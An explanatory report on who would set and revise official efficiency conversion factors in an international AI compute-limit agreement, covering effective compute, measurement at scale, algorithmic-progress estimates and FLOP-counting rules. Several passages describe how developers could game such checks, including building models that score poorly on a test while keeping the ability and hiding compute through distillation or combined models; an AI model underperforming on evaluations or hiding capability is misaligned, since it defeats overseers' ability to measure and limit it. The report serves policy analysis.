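# Who Would Set and Revise Official Efficiency Conversion Factors in an International AI Compute Agreement

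## What is an efficiency conversion factor, and why would a compute agreement need one?

An efficiency conversion factor is a multiplier that expresses how much extra computation a better AI training method is worth. If a new method achieves with one unit of computation what an older reference method achieves with four, its factor is 4. An international agreement to limit AI training could use official factors to hold developers who use different methods to the same limit. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. There are only a few drafts, and most of those that state a limit state it as an amount of computation, with no adjustment for method.

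### Training compute and staged limits

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. Each step, such as a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP in a training run, and raw compute is that total unadjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, because real runs fall short of the rated speed.

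The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that limits on capability would be ideal. MIRI chose to limit compute instead because nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, and the paper warns that a dangerous model may then be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate compute before training from the model's design and the amount of training data, and they plan large runs closely because these tie up tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can also check the figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data.

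Compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and defend it mainly because better proxies are much harder to measure.

A limit of this kind can rise over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an agreement that caps training compute and then raises the cap in gradual steps, each taken once the parties judge that a stated condition has been met. The step ceiling is the largest training run allowed at a given step. Raising the cap far enough amounts to ending the agreement.

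### Why a fixed raw limit loosens by itself

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. Better model designs, training techniques and data all contribute to it, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that data quality accounts for most of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats this progress either as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. The latter is a problem for a treaty that limits compute, because models trained within a fixed limit could become more capable over time.

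Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and methods become three times as efficient each year. That rate is at the low end of the estimates gathered in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which go up to 60 times a year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP is still lawful, but it yields a model that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP at the start. If the parties then raise the raw FLOP limit fourfold, the effective limit will be 36 times what it was at the start.

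The ceiling would probably do little to stop this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated what fraction of them developers could still have produced under caps of various sizes. The paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Efficiency would keep rising during a halt unless the agreement also restricted research.

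### Effective compute

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by a conversion factor:

E = m × C

Here C is raw compute, m is the conversion factor and E is effective compute. One fixed training recipe, the baseline method, has a factor of 1 by definition. For any other method, the starting point is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the baseline method would need to match the other method's performance. Researchers measure this gain, but the official conversion factor that the agreement adopts can differ from it.

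Under a step ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, a developer may use at most 4×10^25 divided by m raw FLOP, where m is the conversion factor. That limit is 10^25 raw FLOP if m is 4, and half that, 5×10^24, if m is 8. Whoever sets m therefore sets the limit on raw FLOP, even if the ceiling in the treaty stays the same.

Any error in m produces a proportional error in the result. If a method's true gain is 8 and its official factor is 4, the developer may lawfully spend 10^25 raw FLOP, which is worth 8×10^25 in baseline terms, or twice the ceiling. If the true gain is 4 and the official factor is 8, the developer loses half the compute that the parties meant to allow. An underestimate reduces safety, while an overestimate prevents developers from training a model that could have been beneficial. Cautious parties would therefore tend to set factors high, and developers would object.

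Lowering the raw limit as methods improve would be simpler than using conversion factors, but it works tolerably only if developers use similar methods. If one developer uses the baseline method and another uses a method with a gain of 8, a raw limit of 4×10^25 FLOP lets the second reach 3.2×10^26 in baseline terms. Cutting the limit to 5×10^24 brings the second developer back to 4×10^25 but leaves the first with an eighth of what the agreement intended. Separate factors for each method hold both developers to the same effective level. They still give the efficient developer some reward for good research, because it reaches that level with an eighth of the computation. However, some institution has to assign a number to each method.

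Factors for training methods would also leave gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to gain capability that thresholds on training compute miss or undercount. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, or use an existing model to train a new one with far less compute (distillation). An official factor could in principle cover distillation, with a large value for m, but not the extra computation during use, which C does not include.

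### Who wants which number

A developer at the ceiling gains from a low factor for its own methods, which lets it train a larger model, and from high factors for its rivals' methods, which limit them to smaller ones. Governments would have similar preferences on behalf of their own companies. The interest is strongest among those with enough chips to reach the ceiling. In the example above, a developer with only enough chips for 3×10^24 raw FLOP has no stake in whether its factor is 4 or 8.

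These preferences would affect the evidence as well as the argument over it. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose flattering evaluations, or build models that do poorly on a test while keeping the ability it is meant to detect. A weak score brings lighter scrutiny under most rules, but under a system of conversion factors it would bring more raw compute, which is more valuable, because a method that looks less efficient gets a lower factor. Keeping a discovery secret would have the same effect, because the developer could go on counting its runs at the old factor.

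Finke expects similar pressure on the conditions for raising a limit. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, and others might try to keep the restrictions in place after they stopped being useful. A conversion factor is open to both kinds of pressure, because the same number can favour one company and handicap another.

### What the draft agreements do instead

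*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Only four state a compute limit: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The other four deal with verification and do not specify a limit.

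| Proposal | Prohibited above (total training FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | 10^22 (monitored) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensed) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensed) |

The highest prohibition threshold is about a thousand times the lowest, a far larger difference than that between conversion factors of 4 and 8. Much of this range reflects different judgments about danger. MIRI deliberately set its ceiling below the training compute of models already in public use, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and estimates that a run at that ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take.

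All of these are limits on raw compute, and their drafters know that such limits become less effective as methods improve. One response is to stop methods from improving, so that m barely changes. MIRI's draft restricts research on better algorithms and would probably apply a "whitelist" to monitored runs, which could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but warns that other states might find compliance hard to verify. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, takes a similar approach. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of that plan, the plan's US-China deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033. The more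 compute the parties allow, the more any failure of the research restrictions would matter.

The alternative is to let methods improve and adjust the limit in response. MIRI's draft permits changes to its thresholds as needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would meet regularly and have the power to revise limits quickly. They cite the European Union's AI Act as a precedent, since it lets the European Commission update the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without full parliamentary approval. They suggest that the panel could run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. This comparison is very close to measuring a compute-equivalent gain, but the proposal uses the result to change everyone's limit and doesn't assign a factor to any particular method.

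*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating how companies divide their compute. Under one of its options for domestic rules, companies must devote a minimum share, for instance 70%, to serving outside users, and another, for instance 25%, to safety work that they publish. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the shares accordingly. This approach needs no table of conversion factors, but the government can correct the shares only after capabilities have changed.

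### Heim and Koessler's case against effective compute

In 2024 Heim and Koessler compared effective compute with training compute and other metrics as a possible regulatory unit, and recommended against using it in regulation for the time being. On their rough scale, effective compute tracked risk somewhat better than training compute and would need updating less often, but it was harder to measure, easier to game and harder for outsiders to verify.

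Heim and Koessler's main concern was that effective compute has no meaning until someone picks a measure of performance. Prediction error on held-out text falls smoothly as compute grows, but it is a poor guide to real-world impact. Tests of practical ability are closer to what regulators care about, but scores can jump suddenly and companies can game the tests. Researchers had not agreed on which measure to use, or on whether to apply it before or after the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Verification might also require access to trade secrets, and publishing the results could show competitors how far a company's methods had advanced. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was best suited to companies' internal use for now, though they called it highly promising and wanted research on a standard version.

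Two features of an agreement with step ceilings change how much these objections matter. First, Heim and Koessler were assessing a threshold used as a filter, to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. An error in a filter leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missed review, whereas an error in a ceiling wrongly allows or forbids the run itself, so the case for accurate measurement is stronger. Second, an official table of factors would largely remove their objection that nobody can know a model's effective compute before training it, for methods already listed. The developer would look up m, estimate C and know before starting whether the run was lawful. Whoever wrote the table would have to deal with the uncertainty instead.

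### No official factors yet

Governments have not come close to adopting such a table. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. In early December, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) still listed as open questions what the limits are, how to measure them and who monitors compliance. Fauchet expected any standard to need revisiting within a year or two.

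If states negotiated an agreement based on effective compute, they could have a technical secretariat, the agreement's permanent professional staff, set the factors. They could appoint an expert panel to revise the factors on fixed dates. Or they could let developers report factors for their own methods, subject to audit.

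## How well can an efficiency factor be measured?

Researchers can measure how much compute a training method saves, and in small experiments they can do so fairly precisely. A treaty would need the figure for runs at its step ceiling, which could be millions of times larger. The measured saving also changes with the baseline, the test and the size of the run, so no method has a single true factor.

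### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP. If f(10^20) is 5, the new method needs only 2×10^19 FLOP to match what the old one does with 10^20. One experiment of any size is enough to find f if it has the same value at every C. If the method is scale-dependent, meaning that f changes with C, a value measured at one size of run is wrong at another.

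An official conversion factor is the value of this function, f, at one point, with the baseline as the old method. C is then the run's effective compute, so it is natural to evaluate f at the step ceiling. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, the factor would be f(4×10^25). That factor would misstate the effective compute of smaller runs, but those are below the limit anyway.

The shape of f depends on how quickly each method's prediction error falls as compute grows. Suppose the error, minus the minimum that no model can go below, is proportional to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one. Then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a and b are equal, f is constant. If the new method's error falls faster, f keeps growing as long as the pattern holds.

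### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues compared two kinds of language model, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. An LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates the words in a passage directly to one another.

To rate individual components, they trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They swapped one modern component for an older one and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. It needed 1.17× as much with an older activation function, 1.44× with an older way of encoding word order, 1.87× with the normalisation step in its older position, and 1.67× with an older optimiser.

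The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate ones. Reverting four components together raised the compute needed by 1.33×, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 3.55×. For the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9×, whereas the separate gains multiply to 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in its own car because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. The measured figures also depend on how the analyst reads the data. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole step.

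*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a separate set of experiments. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data raised efficiency by 12.0× and better model recipes by 3.7×, which multiply to 44×. But when measured together, the 2025 recipe and data improved on the 2019 pair by about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year.

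Based on either study's results, an agency that rated techniques separately and multiplied the ratings would set the factor about three times too high. The developer would then get about a third of the compute the parties meant to allow. To avoid this, the agency would have to test complete recipes, or at least the common combinations of techniques.

### Gains that grow with scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models improved. The Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to reach an error of 5.3 and 29× less to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the efficiency factor f grows roughly as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

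Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested showed no such growth. A Transformer with its newer components replaced by older ones had almost the same exponent as the modern version, which suggests that a test using little compute is good enough for changes of that kind. But it is hard to know in advance whether a new technique is of that kind.

A small test can greatly understate an efficiency gain that grows with scale. For example, a 2020 rule for dividing up a compute budget put most additional compute into making the model larger. Its 2022 replacement, Chinchilla scaling, increases model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching. It gives only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7× at 1.3×10^22 and about 85× at 4×10^25, if the formula still holds at that last scale.

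Researchers disagree about the efficiency gains from even well-known techniques. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a constant 2×, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain rises with scale. One estimated 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimated 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

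Scale-dependence also makes measured progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% each year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. A treaty with an old baseline would therefore have large factors that change with every new ceiling. A recent baseline would keep the factors smaller and steadier, at least until a new design's advantage over it grew with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM.

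### Measuring at the ceiling

The most direct way to measure f(4×10^25) is to train a model with the baseline method using 4×10^25 FLOP, then find the least compute the new method needs to match it. But both runs are subject to the ceiling and would produce models at the limit of what the agreement allows. Nobody could know beforehand how much raw compute the second run may lawfully use, because that depends on the factor being measured. If the testers assume a gain of 4 and train with 10^25 FLOP, but the true gain is 8, the test exceeds the ceiling twofold. Before raising the ceiling, the parties would want factors for the new level, which would require test runs above the current limit.

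Such tests would also be expensive. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, which implies about $40 million for the baseline run alone. Companies would have little commercial reason to pay for that run, since the baseline would usually be out of date.

The alternative is to train models at several smaller sizes, fit a curve and extend it. Gundlach and colleagues did this, but Anson Ho, reviewing the field for Epoch AI in February 2026, objected to how far they extended the curve. Their experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP (less than 10^17 for the LSTM), yet they drew conclusions about runs of around 10^23 FLOP. The effect of scale might change over those five orders of magnitude.

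The paper's own sensitivity analysis supports the objection. Its central estimate is that methods became 3,360× more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but this ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×. The curves fit closely, with margins of 0.001 or less on the exponents, so most of the uncertainty comes from tuning, data and the length of the extrapolation. A treaty with a ceiling of 4×10^25 would require a longer extrapolation, more than six orders of magnitude even from Patel and Han's largest runs.

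A safety margin would not fully solve this, because the errors go in both directions. Factors based on small tests would be too low for methods that improve with scale and too high for methods that work only on small models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. The contest's founder has said that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually harms large ones.

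Scale-dependence makes a compute limit more effective in one respect, because the limit would hold back part of the gain from methods developers already know. Forethought calculates from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. But each time the parties raised the limit, the factors for scale-dependent methods would rise too, even if nobody had invented anything new.

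### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers' estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. They indicate how quickly official factors would go out of date, but they can't supply a factor for any particular method.

Researchers still compare new estimates with one from 2024 by Ho and colleagues, who analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about 3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its range of roughly 2× to 6×. Ho and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that they do not, and that this could bias the result in either direction. For instance, if developers with better methods also train larger models, the analysis cannot cleanly separate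 the effect of methods from the effect of size. In the Epoch AI review, Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower and calls the criticism potentially devastating.

The estimates in that review range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their margins of error. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This includes gains from post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a product). Ho also gives a reason to doubt rates this high. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms do not look that different.

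Aaron Scher's estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is higher. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, found the least compute any of them had needed to reach each level of capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell. A weighted average across levels gave about 60× a year, and the median was 16×. Scher expected 20× for the next year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

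One commenter on Scher's full post argued that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and got 44× and 16×, and the commenter conceded the point. Other objections are harder to answer. The rates for different capability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the same commenter forecast a fall of nearly 13× over the following year on the same index.

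Scher measured how quickly developers catch up to a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because latecomers can train on the output of the leader's model. A conversion factor is closer to frontier efficiency, since it compares two methods at the same level of performance without help from a stronger model. Scher's figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast official factors would need to rise, though they are useful as a warning of how soon others could match a model trained at the ceiling.

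Later work in 2026 has mostly produced lower figures, often for narrower quantities. Patel and Han's 1.57× a year covers small models and public data. Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun gives about 1.6×, with the data and model size fixed. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates to get about 2.5×. Half the weight in that figure is on the compute needed to run a model, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates is falling about 3× a year. A factor for training compute should exclude that half.

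| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1× | none as a yearly rate |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
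| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three well-known figures of 3× to 4× a year describe different things. Byrnes suspects that one of them, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, counts some hardware gains as algorithmic ones. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training models, estimates that improvements in core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, total less than 10×.

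An average rate also hides large differences between models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A factor based only on developer and release date would therefore be badly wrong for many training runs.

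### What is hardest to rate

Data quality is hard to rate because the usual measure, prediction error, depends on the text being predicted. Researchers who compare training data have to use tests of ability instead, so the answer depends on the test. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. On these, the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggest that little of the specialised material helps with such questions, and they expect coding tests to give very different numbers. Comparisons of model recipes also depended on the test. At the largest budget, one recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks but better on prediction error. Mertens and colleagues found that their 7.5× gain became 11× on a mathematics test.

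Data and algorithms are also difficult to separate. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the improvement to data but notes that recent advances in training recipes are closely tied to data. Gundlach suspects that better data at a fixed size contributed only about a 2× to 4× gain in the GPT-2 comparison, and that developers gained more from using larger datasets and not repeating text. Patel and Han add that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which need more text than strict filtering leaves.

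Distillation, or training one model with the help of another, can produce very large efficiency factors. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of around 30×, but only if BERT's own training compute is excluded. The gain also depends on having a stronger model to learn from. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer surpass it with 10^25 FLOP. So a factor of 30 would be about right for a small distilled copy but far too high for a frontier model.

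Post-training poses a different problem because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about 10× the training compute. But the reinforcement learning behind these models, which rewards successful answers, may barely work below a certain model size because small models succeed too rarely to learn from it. A small-scale experiment could therefore miss the gain entirely. Forethought knows of no study that shows how the gain varies with compute, and says the main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed measure.

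Compute used to answer questions is outside C, but it can still distort a factor. A model allowed to think for longer will score higher, so its training method will look more efficient. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. If the exchange works equally well in reverse, giving one model ten times as much compute per answer could make its training look 10 to 100 times as efficient.

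### What a measurement protocol must fix

A measurement protocol has to start with a complete baseline recipe, including its settings, because tuning can matter as much as the methods. When Gundlach and colleagues dropped one recommended setting from their LSTM, its error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. A rough reading of their fitted curve suggests that the same improvement would otherwise have taken about eight times the compute. Developers would have a reason to tune the baseline well and the new method poorly, because that produces a low factor. The protocol should therefore require equal tuning effort for both. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates across several model sizes and ran each point on their scaling curves at least three times with different random starts. They still expect the true uncertainty to be larger than their stated margins, because they could not search every setting.

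The protocol also has to state the scale at which the factor applies, the sizes of the test runs and the method for extending the curve from those runs to that scale. Without a fixed method, each side could choose the curve that gave the number it wanted. Both runs need the same rules for counting FLOP, including the compute used to generate any synthetic data. Software that keeps chips busier should not raise the factor, because the raw count already includes the extra FLOP it lets a developer perform.

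A combined index is probably a safer test than any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so measurements can continue after models have mastered the older tests. But the index reduces ability to a single number, and developers have different strengths. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Giving more weight to coding would therefore tend to raise Anthropic's factors and reduce the compute it may use. The protocol would also have to cap the compute each model may use per answer.

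The right rule for training data depends on what the factor measures. To rate an architecture, testers would train both models on the same text, and to rate a dataset, they would use the same architecture for both. A complete recipe includes its own data, so the protocol would need to specify whether that data may include the output of stronger models, and testers would have to keep the test questions out of it.

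Finally, the protocol has to specify who may see the technique. Every NanoGPT speedrun record comes with full documentation, but companies would not publish their most valuable methods that way. A developer could instead run the comparison on its own machines and report only the compute and the scores. Inspectors then could not tell whether the developer had held back on tuning, used a stronger model's output or trained on the test questions. To check, they would need the code, the data and the training logs, which together reveal most of the technique.

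## What exactly would the official table contain?

An official table could take four forms. It could give a single factor each year for all developers, or a factor for each technique with a rule for combining them. It could give a procedure for measuring each training run's factor from smaller trial runs. Or it could be a closed list of approved techniques, which would bar new methods and so keep raw FLOP usable as a measure. In every case, the parties would first have to define the raw compute, C, and that definition can matter as much as the factor.

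The same imagined training run can test all four. Suppose the ceiling is 4×10^25 effective FLOP and the parties fixed the baseline method two years ago. A developer plans a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The model will train on 10 trillion tokens, including three trillion tokens of synthetic data generated by the developer's previous model. That previous model has 500 billion active parameters and took 2×10^25 FLOP to train.

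### Which compute counts

*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates training compute at six FLOP per active parameter per token: two for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct it. By that formula, the run takes 6×10^24 FLOP with its 100 billion active parameters. Counting all trillion parameters would give 6×10^25, which exceeds the ceiling even with a conversion factor of 1. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters because the chips use only those to process each token. The conversion factor therefore has to account for any benefit from the other 900 billion.

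The synthetic data is harder to deal with. Writing it took two FLOP per active parameter per token, or 3×10^24 in all.

| What counts | C (FLOP) | Highest factor that keeps the run lawful |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run | 6×10^24 | 6.7 |
| Also the writing of the synthetic data | 9×10^24 | 4.4 |
| Also the training of the model that wrote it | 2.9×10^25 | 1.4 |

Erben and colleagues would use the first row. They count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces inputs tailored to that model's current state, which excludes generating text that any developer could reuse. They also say auditors would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. However, they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model and should therefore count.

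In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would use the last row. They want to count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, mainly because of what they call the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of a more powerful teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1. They say that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows this omission, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines count the teacher model.

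When distillation uses a teacher model's probabilities for each possible next word, Erben and colleagues count the computation the teacher performs while teaching but not its original training. A developer could avoid having the teaching computation counted by having the teacher write ordinary text instead. A treaty that adopted their rules would therefore favour text over probabilities as a way of passing on the same knowledge.

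Whoever writes the table has to coordinate it with the counting rule. The teacher's contribution counts twice if C includes the teacher's training and the table also has a high factor for distillation, and it doesn't count at all if neither includes it. The teacher is an older model trained with older methods, so its compute would need its own, lower factor. If it generates data for five successors, the rule must settle whether its training counts in full for each one or is divided among them.

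Casper and colleagues count failed experiments, but Erben and colleagues leave them out, arguing that they advance the field in general more than any one model. Leaving them out is riskier under a ceiling than under a reporting threshold, since a developer could train ten versions up to the limit and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves capabilities too.

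There are at least three approaches to reused models:

- Casper and colleagues exempt resources that are already openly available, because everyone can use them for free. They suggest an exception for anything the same developer released within about the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count back at zero.
- Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest constituent, 10^25, although they admit that developers could hide compute this way.
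- MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ignores the original training and limits what comes after it. Any model that predates the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, a tenth of the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues chose a separate limit because between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them are free to download.

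C is an estimate even with the rules settled. Developers can calculate it from the model's design, as above, or from the number of chips, their rated speed, the hours they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by about 1.4× on average across 23 models. They propose requiring both and taking the geometric mean. A 1.4× error in C has the same effect on effective compute as the same error in the factor. Governments also have little means of checking the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on what developers reported.

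### One yearly factor for everyone

The simplest table has one row for each year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a common estimate, the factor after two years is 9. The imagined run then counts as 5.4×10^25 effective FLOP (counting only the final run) and is unlawful. At 2× a year, the factor is 4 and the run is well within the ceiling. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the factor is 100 and nobody may use more than 4×10^23 raw FLOP. Because every developer has the same factor, this table amounts to a limit on raw FLOP that falls each year.

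The parties would only have to agree on a start date and a rate. They could revise the rate annually or fix it permanently in the treaty. Inspectors would not need to know a developer's methods, which is a large advantage because companies guard them closely.

A single developer can do little to manipulate an industry-wide rate, but it can use better methods than average. The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found is far bigger than two years of average progress at most estimated rates. A yearly factor also misses sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of progress. A developer who found the next such method could exceed the intended limit several times over without breaking any rule.

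If the parties revised the rate from published evidence, leading companies would have some influence over it. Erben and colleagues see this problem in a related scheme that ties a threshold to the largest known training run, because companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. Under a yearly factor, progress would look slower than it was if several leading companies kept their best methods secret.

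### A factor for each technique

A technique table would have separate entries for mixture-of-experts and synthetic data. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts range from 2× to 20×. Suppose the entry for synthetic data is 3 and the run's factor is the product of the two entries. If the entry for mixture-of-experts is 2, the factor is 6 and the run is lawful at 3.6×10^25 effective FLOP. If the entry is 7, the factor is 21 and the run's effective compute is three times the ceiling.

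Because such gains usually don't multiply in full, the table also needs a rule for combinations. The rule could reduce the product by a fixed proportion or give each common combination its own factor. If testers measured the two techniques together and found a gain of 4, the table would list 4 for the pair. Rating combinations separately is more accurate but quickly becomes unmanageable, because twenty techniques make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

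Someone would also have to decide what counts as one technique. The imagined model uses a tenth of its parameters on each token, while another might use half, and the two probably should not get the same factor. A model trained on 1% synthetic data should not get the same factor as one trained on 90% either. The table would need bands for these quantities, and developers would design models to fall just inside the more favorable band.

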